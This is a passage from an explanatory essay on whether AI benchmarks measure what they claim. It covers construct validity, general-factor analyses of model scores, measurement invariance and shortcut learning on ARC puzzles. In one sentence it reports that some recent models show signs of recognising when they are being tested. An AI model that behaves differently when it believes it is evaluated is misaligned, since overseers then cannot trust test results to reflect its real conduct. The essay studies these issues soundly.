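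Borsboom's main objection to networks is that they can unambiguously identify "few, if any" theoretical terms in psychology. Suppose a network links reasoning only to good working memory and success at syllogisms. In language models, the amount of computing power used in training might fit that description just as well.

Freiesleben replies that psychologists have thin networks because it is hard to give the same people hundreds of tests, whereas it is easy to test the same models on more tasks. This answers the objection only in part, because if nearly all scores rise with computing power, a thousand more tasks will fit both interpretations as well as the first two did. A network can rule out a rival interpretation only if it includes a prediction that would be false under that interpretation.

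### A small network for reasoning

Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, means working out what follows from the information given. Freiesleben's example of a reasoning network includes syllogisms, planning problems and number sequences to continue, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The table includes some of his predictions and adds others that would help rule out rival explanations.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
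|---|---|
| Models that are better at sequences are also better at syllogisms and planning. | Rankings on the three kinds of task have little to do with each other. |
| Scores on these tasks agree more with each other than with scores on history trivia. | Trivia scores agree with them just as closely. |
| Better reasoners have better working memory, the ability to keep several pieces of information available at once. | Models with excellent reasoning scores often have very poor working memory. |
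| Replacing familiar words with invented ones, without changing the logic, barely affects scores. | Scores fall sharply. |
| Among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, better reasoners make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar tax forms. | Reasoning scores are no guide to mistakes on the forms. |

Computing power could explain success in the first and third rows, but not in the last, where the models have similar amounts of it. Memorised answers could explain high scores on well-known syllogisms, but not on new ones with invented words. A model that passed all these tests might still have some other attribute that nobody has thought of, so the network would not satisfy Borsboom. But it would include several tests whose results could count against the claim that the puzzles measure reasoning.

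A failed prediction can have several explanations. Suppose that trivia scores agree with syllogism scores as closely as sequence scores do. The syllogisms may be so well known that models answer them from memory, in which case the syllogism test is bad. Reasoning and factual knowledge may develop together in language models, in which case the theory is wrong. Or the testers may have compared tiny models with huge ones that were better at everything. New syllogisms would help to check the first explanation, and comparing models of similar size would help to check the last. If trivia scores still agreed as closely after both checks, the network would need to change. Cronbach and Meehl insist on fresh data after any such change, because otherwise researchers could keep adjusting the theory until it fitted the results they already had.

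### Theories of human minds

Freiesleben would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI. He admits that it may not fit language models, but he would use it anyway because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person, so the technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one. In *Position* (2025), Sühr and colleagues argue instead that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests specifically for it.

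The risk of applying concepts from human psychology to models is clearest with emotions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but that human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that can come to harm. Reasoning is easier to apply to models, since the validity of a conclusion doesn't depend on who reaches it. But reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that some models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory. People need working memory to keep track of the steps in an argument, but a language model can write the steps down and read them back, so it may be able to reason well without much of what psychologists call working memory.

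When theory and results conflict in this way, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate their tests properly. That is sensible when the benchmark is sloppy, but as a general rule it could lead researchers to dismiss evidence that a theory of human minds doesn't apply to machines. Cronbach and Meehl advise putting more trust in the theory or the benchmark according to which has more independent support. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a century of support in people, but that support doesn't automatically extend to language models.

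### Matching the evidence to the claim

No complete network for AI exists. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a missing piece" and asks what people can justifiably claim in the meantime. Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim and work out what evidence it needs. A claim may concern a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. The further the claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs.

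Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as their main example. The narrowest claim based on a GPQA score is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects. GPQA measures this directly, so the main concerns are whether the questions cover the subjects fairly and whether the result would hold in other settings. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which is encouraging, but Salaudeen and colleagues would still check for gaps in coverage and compare the results with other science tests.

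To support the broader claim that the model is good at answering scientific questions in general, its GPQA score has to predict something else, such as its results in real graduate exams. Such a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. For example, scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems might reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra, and a tester could confirm this by marking the algebra, without deciding whether either test measures "mathematical reasoning".

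The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability. To support it, testers would have to show that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and separate reasoning from memorised knowledge. GPQA's designers took a step towards that separation by testing people who could use Google, but the time limits make the comparison with AI uneven. A further claim, that the model is good at medical diagnosis, would require showing how the scientific reasoning in GPQA relates to medical reasoning, and how medical reasoning relates to correct diagnoses. Salaudeen and colleagues also require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, so a claim about sorting emergency patients needs more support than one about puzzle games.

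The competing definitions of AGI also call for different kinds of validation. OpenAI's definition comes closest to a criterion because testers can measure performance on paid work directly. The hardest questions would be whether the sample of work is fair and whether the results hold in real workplaces. The definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues concern constructs, so a high score on a benchmark based on either can count as strong evidence of AGI only after a network of predictions has succeeded.

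## Do different benchmarks measure different abilities?

The small network for reasoning included a prediction that scores on reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on knowledge tests. Researchers can check this by running many models on many benchmarks, and so far the prediction has mostly failed. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, whatever they are supposed to measure. People's test scores show a weaker version of this pattern, and psychologists have argued about its cause for more than a century.

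### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most to have a good memory and good spatial skills. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between such tests as about .45 to .50. Spearman suggested that the correlations were due to a single underlying attribute, which he called g, for general intelligence.

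In psychology, the general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across different tests. In people, it accounts for about 40 to 50% of all variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates this statistical fact from the causal claim that people have one mental capacity that makes their scores rise and fall together. The statistical fact is secure, since general factors extracted from sets of tests designed by different people correlate at above .95. The causal claim is still in dispute, and finding a general factor in AI scores would leave the same question open for AI.

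### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few weighted sums. Suppose a large group of models takes three tests, and the scores on every pair of tests correlate at .80.

1. The analyst rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The total variance of the three tests is then 3.
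2. The analyst looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could increase the variance just by choosing bigger weights. This sum is the first component. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3.
3. Adding three unweighted scores gives a variance of 3 + 6 × .80 = 7.8, which is 1 for each test plus twice the correlation for each of the three pairs. The weights divide this by 3, so the first component has a variance of 2.6.
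4. The first component therefore holds 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance.

If the tests correlate at .40 instead, the same steps give a variance of 1.8 and a share of 60%. If they don't correlate at all, the first component still holds 33%, so a share means little without a comparison to what chance would produce. The share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests that all correlate at .40 give a first component of only 46%, so a small set of benchmarks can look more unified than a large one with the same correlations.

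Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test, such as the effect of an odd answer format. For the three tests that correlate at .80, it would attribute 80% of the variance to the general factor instead of 87%. Principal component analysis does not separate the two kinds of variation, so, as Kearns points out, quirks of individual benchmarks can end up in its estimates of ability.

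### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac took their data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. On 8 March 2024 it listed scores for 3,862 models. Many were close copies of each other, which could have inflated the correlations, so the researchers kept only 591 reasonably distinct models. They compared these models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common-sense reasoning.

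The correlations were all positive and averaged .73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, considerably more than in people. One reason is that the tests were very reliable, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. But the six shortest tests, with at most 53 questions each, still correlated at .63 on average. Another reason is that the tests covered a narrower range than a full IQ test, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler IQ tests are similarly narrow, and they correlate at only .55 to .60 in people.

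Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four separate abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory below the general factor. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor that combined knowledge and reading. Some of the correlations are hard to reconcile with a distinct mathematical ability. A test of algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated at .84 with a test of law, business ethics and philosophy, but at only .63 with a test of elementary mathematics. Correcting for each test's reported reliability gives about .88 and .70, so measurement error doesn't explain the gap.

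Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid claiming to have found general intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that language models may show achievement, meaning skill built up through training, rather than intelligence, which requires solving problems the test-taker hasn't seen before. The distinction resembles Chollet's objection to chess. Ilić and Gignac mention this argument but conclude that their data can't settle it. A correlation table looks the same whether models worked out the answers or had learned how to produce them.

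### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and asked whether the general factor had changed over time. The main comparison uses four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), MATH (competition math problems), and HumanEval (programming tasks).

| Period of release | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
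|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers in 2023 all used the same method, training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. They improved most on hard mathematics and science, and a second dimension seemed to appear in the benchmark scores.

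Four models are far too few to show this. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component held at least 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance produces large components even more easily with four models, so the final figure in the table is compatible with a strong general factor and with none. Krakauer acknowledges in an appendix that the test for extra factors cannot be applied to four models, and calls the second dimension a "descriptive observation".

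A better comparison adds the science questions of GPQA to the other four benchmarks and has seven models in each period. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 77% in the middle of 2024. Krakauer attributes this to "real architectural divergence". The random shuffles confirm that a general factor existed in both periods, but they don't test whether it shrank. Choosing a few different models could also have changed either figure.

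The benchmarks may also have become too easy. If every model scores between 94% and 96% on GSM8K, the remaining differences come from a handful of ambiguous or badly marked problems and will correlate only weakly with scores on other benchmarks. The first component would then shrink even if one ability still lay behind all the scores. Krakauer recognises that a benchmark near its ceiling stops distinguishing between models, which makes periods hard to compare.

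The general factor still appears in a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its benchmarks differ from Krakauer's, so it can't show whether the factor is weaker than in 2023, but it is evidence against the idea that reasoning models have split the general factor into separate ones.

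Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −.24, which Krakauer interprets as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. The first component was almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, and a model's deviations from its own average must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks and equal leftover variation, the average correlation between the leftovers must be −.25, which is almost exactly Krakauer's figure.

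### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Unlike these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) was designed to check whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 covered safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests.

They first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings could not be trusted, leaving 48 for the main analysis. On four of the eight, the best model was barely ahead of the middle one. On the other four, the rankings seemed to depend on which models followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items required a two-step route, such as west and then north. Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong.

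The design comes from Campbell and Fiske's grid, in which researchers measure every trait by every method. Nobody has built AI benchmarks to fill such a grid. Desai and colleagues instead labeled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, based mostly on its designers' descriptions. They ranked the models on every benchmark and correlated the rankings.

Excluding summarisation, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly, on average, than those with different labels (a difference of 0.00). Summarisation was an exception, but its two benchmarks were also the only ones in the analysis scored by counting the word pairs a summary shares with a reference text. That scoring rule might explain the exception just as well as a distinct summarisation ability would.

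#### Checking individual answers

Overall scores can hide differences in which questions models get right, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers. They used item response theory, a set of methods that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In the simplest version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

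where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them twice, once using a single ability estimate per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate estimate for each. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, separate estimates should predict the hidden answers better. The researchers scored the predictions by how often they gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

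Using separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark improved this score by only .011. Doing the same for two reasoning benchmarks improved it by .016, so the split between reasoning and knowledge mattered less than the differences among reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect some distinctions, since the improvement was .062 when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other rewarded answering harmless ones. But models that refuse more tend to do better on the first kind and worse on the second, and abilities are easiest to tell apart when scores move in opposite directions. This result doesn't show that the method would detect two abilities that usually rise together.

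#### The effect of the score format

Desai and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a format. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers marked by another language model. They estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the agreement between two benchmarks. The coefficient for format (0.275) was about twice the coefficient for concept (0.138). One multiple-choice refusal benchmark produced a ranking of models that was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice tests than to those from other refusal tests.

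Campbell and Fiske found a similar problem with classmates' ratings of schoolchildren. The exact coefficients for format and concept are less certain because the two overlap in the sample. Most of the refusal benchmarks used a language model to grade answers and none of the reasoning benchmarks did, so the researchers had few cases in which they could separate the effects of format and concept.

Design affected measures of bias even more clearly. A benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed much more closely with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias. BBQ, the bias benchmark that AI companies most often report, also seems to measure reasoning. A typical item says that a man and a woman both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is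 biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average (95% confidence interval .07 to .23). A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model has only become better at recognizing missing information.

#### Why strong correlations don't prove there is only one ability

The main results held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so old, weak models don't explain them. But the sample still ranged from models with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to one with 685 billion. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for a general factor, which could hide narrower differences.

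Two attributes can be correlated and still be separate. Across computers sold between 1990 and 2020, processor speed and storage capacity rise together because newer machines have more of both, yet a buyer can upgrade either one without the other. Reasoning and knowledge could be just as separate in language models, even though current benchmark scores provide little evidence of a distinction.

Mathematics benchmarks show signs of measuring a distinct ability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a separate trait for each of many academic subjects. Most of these traits were close to a general trait, but those for high-school and college mathematics and physics differed from it most clearly.

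### What could produce a general factor?

Spearman's explanation would be that models have one shared capacity, and that better models have more of it. If that were true, almost any good benchmark would measure the same thing, which would help anyone using benchmarks to measure progress toward AGI. This explanation predicts a general factor, but other explanations do too.

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general capacity. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 80 of them. Any two tests will share about 64 skills, or 80% of the skills each uses, so their scores will correlate at about .80. With three such tests, the first component would account for 87% of the variance, as in the worked example, even though there is no general capacity. If each test drew on only 40 of the skills, the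 correlation would be about .40 and the first component's share would be 60%. Language models could easily fit this description, because nearly every benchmark requires them to read a question, follow instructions and produce an answer in the right form.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text that mix history, algebra and computer code. A developer who uses more or better text will improve a model's scores in many subjects at once, even if the model learns each subject separately. If this is the main cause, the general factor should weaken as developers specialise, for example by training some models mostly on code. Krakauer's decline from 92% to 77% would fit that prediction if larger samples confirmed it.

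Scores might also correlate because later models are better at everything. Krakauer tested this by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and comparing models only by how far they were above or below the trend. Among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The average correlation fell from .82 to .71, and every correlation stayed positive. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for most of it. The adjusted scores may also reflect narrower abilities. GSM8K correlated at .90 with programming but at only .47 with the science questions in GPQA, while GPQA correlated at .86 with competition mathematics.

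Removing the trend still leaves differences in model size, since companies release large and small models in the same month. It also can't distinguish Spearman's explanation from Thomson's, because a single capacity and many overlapping skills can produce identical correlations. But Thomson's explanation predicts that a new test using few of the usual skills would correlate weakly with the rest, whereas a truly general capacity should help with that test too. The 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used were all text-based and had a lot in common, so they offered little chance to check this prediction.

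### Separating size from ability

Model size may explain what remains. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general factor score correlated at .54 with its number of parameters, and that most of the improvement came below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about dates. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

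Kearns argues that the existing methods each leave something out. Factor analysis allows for measurement error but ignores size, although size is known and affects nearly every score. Scaling laws, which predict performance from size or computing power, do the reverse. Some researchers have combined them with principal component analysis, but that treats the quirks of each benchmark as part of a model's ability. Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and error:

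- ability = weight × log(size) + remainder
- score = loading × ability + error

Each model has several abilities, and each task has a loading for every ability, which is how much the task depends on it. If two models have 8 billion parameters each but one had better training, the remainder (the part of ability that size doesn't predict) can be higher for that model. If one task has confusing instructions that lower both models' scores, the error term can account for the drop, so the estimates of their abilities don't have to fall.

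Kearns also adjusted the scores before fitting the model. A score on a multiple-choice test rarely falls far below the level of guessing and can't exceed 100%, so scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as AI models improve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight line, so the adjustment stretches the scale near both ends to make the scores fit one better.

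In an ordinary factor analysis of the unadjusted scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, adjusting the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rest of the adjustment broke up the dominant factor and including size made hardly any difference. The model also allows its factors to correlate, so a general factor could still be present in what the two largest share.

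The evidence for including size at all is stronger. Including it improved the model on two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise complexity, whether or not Kearns had adjusted the scores. Kearns then tested the model's predictions by leaving out one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and using the weaker 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 when size was the only predictor, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the structured capabilities model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant (p = .64), so the test doesn't show that Kearns's method predicts better than principal components. But both had much lower errors than size alone, so scores on other tasks contain information that the number of parameters does not.

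That information need not be about a general capacity. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of scale, since a developer can also improve a model of fixed size by training it on more text. Ilić and Gignac wanted to account for training data but could not get the details for enough models. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving each of several copies of one model extra training in a different subject. If training in mathematics raised scores in law and history as much as training in those subjects did, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared capacity than any correlation between finished models.

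## Does a right answer show the ability the test was built to detect?

Schools and employers rely on exams because people who pass them usually have other abilities too. A teenager who does well on the SAT, an American college entrance test, can probably also follow a lecture and remember it the next day, although the SAT tests neither. A language model produces its answers differently from a person and may lack abilities that nearly every human test-taker has, so someone has to check whether its score supports the same inference.

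*Position* compares giving human tests to AI with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that vocabulary is a reasonable sign of intelligence in children who grew up with the same language, but a model's developers choose the text from which it learns words. He also notes that twenty hours of practice raises a person's SAT score by about 115 points, and that models train on far more practice material than anyone could memorise in that time.

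### An IQ test for language models

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave most of a standard IQ test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, to six models from 2023 and 2024. The average person scores 100 on each of its scales. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning, which involves picture puzzles. It did better than 99.7% of people on the verbal scale and better than 0.3% on the perceptual one. The three scores average 116, which would suggest a fairly bright person but is almost useless as a description of GPT-4o.

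Even a high score may not show the same ability in a model as in a person. In one of the memory tests, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it, which requires keeping the digits in mind. A model has the whole string in its prompt and can refer back to it. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues later wrote harder tests with strings of up to 1,600 characters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on any of the four memory tests. Human memory doesn't work like that, so the score probably reflects accurate copying and sorting more than memory in the human sense.

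The new tests also presented the same kind of algebra problem in words and in pictures of balanced scales. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the problems in words and 28% of those in pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that such gaps come from a fundamental limit in how the models are built, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both. The score for spotting what was missing from a picture also rose, from 53% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 80% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The relations between abilities can therefore change from one generation of models to the next, so a test validated on older models may need checking again.

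### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance, which chess lacked as a test of both people and machines, has a formal definition. *Position* takes it from a 1993 paper by the psychologist William Meredith:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

- X is the test-taker's answers.
- ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure.
- g is the group the test-taker belongs to, here people or models.
- F is the probability distribution of the answers.

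Once you know how able a test-taker is, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change your prediction of its answers. For items marked right or wrong, a person and a model of equal ability must have the same chance of getting each item right. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces this item-by-item version to Scheuneman, who proposed it in 1979 to find questions biased against groups of people. The definition allows models to outscore people, as long as they do so because they have more of the ability.

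Suppose a reasoning test has two items, a famous riddle and a new puzzle in pictures. A group of people and a group of models all have the same reasoning ability, which is 0 on the scale used in item response theory. Both items have a difficulty of 0 for people. The models have read the riddle many times, so its difficulty for them is −2, but they are bad at reading pictures, so the puzzle's difficulty is 2. The formula from item response theory then gives these chances of success:

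| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Famous riddle | 50% | 88% |
| Picture puzzle | 50% | 12% |
| Average score out of 2 | 1 | 1 |

The people and the models have the same average score, but neither item is invariant. If the testers drop the picture puzzle because some models can't process images, the models will seem to reason much better than the people. Anyone who interpreted the 88% using the riddle's difficulty for people would estimate the models' ability at 2 instead of 0.

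In practice nobody knows the test-takers' true ability, so testers usually compare people and models with the same total score. Among those with one right answer, half of the people will have solved the riddle, compared with 98% of the models, and the testers would notice that difference. If training had instead made both items easier for the models by the same amount, half of the models with one right answer would have solved the riddle, just like the people, and the testers would notice nothing. This check can find items that favour models more than the other items do, but it can't find an advantage that is equal on every item.

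Invariance can fail even when only the language of the test changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of benchmark items in English and in other languages. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and 32% of those in the academic benchmark MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Poor translations could explain some of this, but a model's mathematical ability should not depend on the language of the test.

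A model can have average scores similar to people's on a personality questionnaire without responding to the content of the statements. These questionnaires often ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for some of them. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for "I am talkative" and 2 for "I am quiet", which averages to 3. In one human sample, the averages for the main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a typical person. *Position* reports that some models give repetitive answers of this kind.

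### Questionnaires that fail to predict behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether questionnaires designed for humans predict how models behave. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then a task related to each topic. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to the same city, and gave advice on everyday moral dilemmas.

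Ranking the models by questionnaire score gave a very different order from ranking them by behaviour, and the correlations between the two rankings were weak or negative. For racism, models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in the neighbourhoods they recommended. The questionnaires had at first seemed to work because the scores followed three patterns known from people, including a positive correlation (.47) between sexism and racism. But some models answered the questionnaires inconsistently. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options on the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer only 19% of the time.

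Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, but a request for a reference letter does not. Some recent models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes any score harder to interpret.

However, the reference letters are a doubtful measure of sexism. The researchers counted stereotyped words, and their list for women includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that mentions "her work" therefore counts as more stereotyped than the same letter about "his work". The housing task is more convincing because it directly compares the neighbourhoods a model recommends to white users with those it recommends to Black users.

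These results don't show that mathematics benchmarks fail in the same way. A model can deny a prejudice that still affects its behaviour, but a mathematics benchmark requires it to solve problems, not describe its own ability. The study's wider lesson is that correlations between tests aren't enough to validate them. The questionnaires correlated with each other much as theory predicted, so a researcher who checked only those correlations would have wrongly concluded that the questionnaires worked.

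### Right answers from unintended rules

A more common worry about tests of ability is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer but has little to do with the ability being tested. Roitblat's example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A person uses common sense to work out that "they" are the councilmen, but a model might get the same answer only because "feared" is more strongly associated with councilmen than with demonstrators in its training text.

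One way to look for shortcuts is to ask models to explain their answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles like Chollet's ARC but simpler. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for both the finished grid and the rule, then judged whether each rule used the idea the puzzle's designers intended, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

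The models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. The choice of digits was arbitrary, but models sometimes relied on their numerical values. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common digits, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it could easily have failed with a different numbering of the colours.

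| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

o3 produced correct grids slightly more often than people did, but it probably did worse when the grid also had to come from the intended rule. The human figure is uncertain because the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended or wrong, the share of people's correct grids with such rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than the table shows. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no digits to distract them.

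Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the model's stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This makes the rules useful evidence of how a model found its answer, but a model could still produce a grid in one way and describe it in another. The researchers also ran 48 test grids three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

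Scores can also understate an ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced a correct grid for 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often found the rule but made a mistake in applying it, such as producing a grid of the wrong size.

### Changing familiar problems

Another way to look for shortcuts is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether scores fall. This doesn't depend on a model's explanation of its own answers. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in two public sets of ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &, and changed nothing else. Averaged over two runs, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 79% to 65% on the first set and from 23% to 15% on a harder one.

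The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in their usual format. Unfamiliar symbols might also be harder for a model to process, which would lower its score even if it had never seen an ARC puzzle. Either way, the original score overstated how well GPT-5.2 could solve such puzzles in a new format. But the model still solved about two thirds of the first set, so shortcuts based on digits can't explain most of its success.

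Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program to generate new puzzles and made 1,600 with it. They tested eight reasoning models that anyone can download, which were not the most capable at the time. The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. They may have trained on the originals, which had been public since 2023, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the original counting puzzles, for example, the solver usually draws the count as separate bars, while in the new ones it has to draw coloured bars or stripes over the existing grid.

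Testing each rule on ten grids is more informative. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved all ten grids for only 23% of the puzzles, and some but not all for another 70%. If it had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten for about 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest. On a benchmark with one test grid per puzzle, many of its successes on the partly solved puzzles would have looked like mastery of the rule.

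The results show that one right answer was weak evidence that these models could apply a rule reliably. Some failures may be slips, since a single wrong cell makes a grid incorrect. People make slips too, and Mondorf and colleagues did not test people on the new puzzles, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than people.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared how models represent different puzzles internally. A model turns a puzzle's text into long lists of numbers, and similar lists suggest that it treats two puzzles as alike. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the lists for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, were more alike than the lists for two that required different operations in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar. This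 is evidence that the model represents something more abstract than the appearance of the grids, but it does not show that the model uses this information to find its answers. To test that, researchers would have to alter the numbers and see whether the answers changed as predicted.

### Does the method matter?

Roitblat thinks that success on a benchmark can never show what caused it. Someone who says "a generally intelligent system would pass this test, and this system passed, so it is generally intelligent" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Roitblat imagines a system that solves ARC puzzles because people have labelled a huge number of possible grids with the right transformations. The system would get high scores, but the people who labelled the grids would have done the reasoning.

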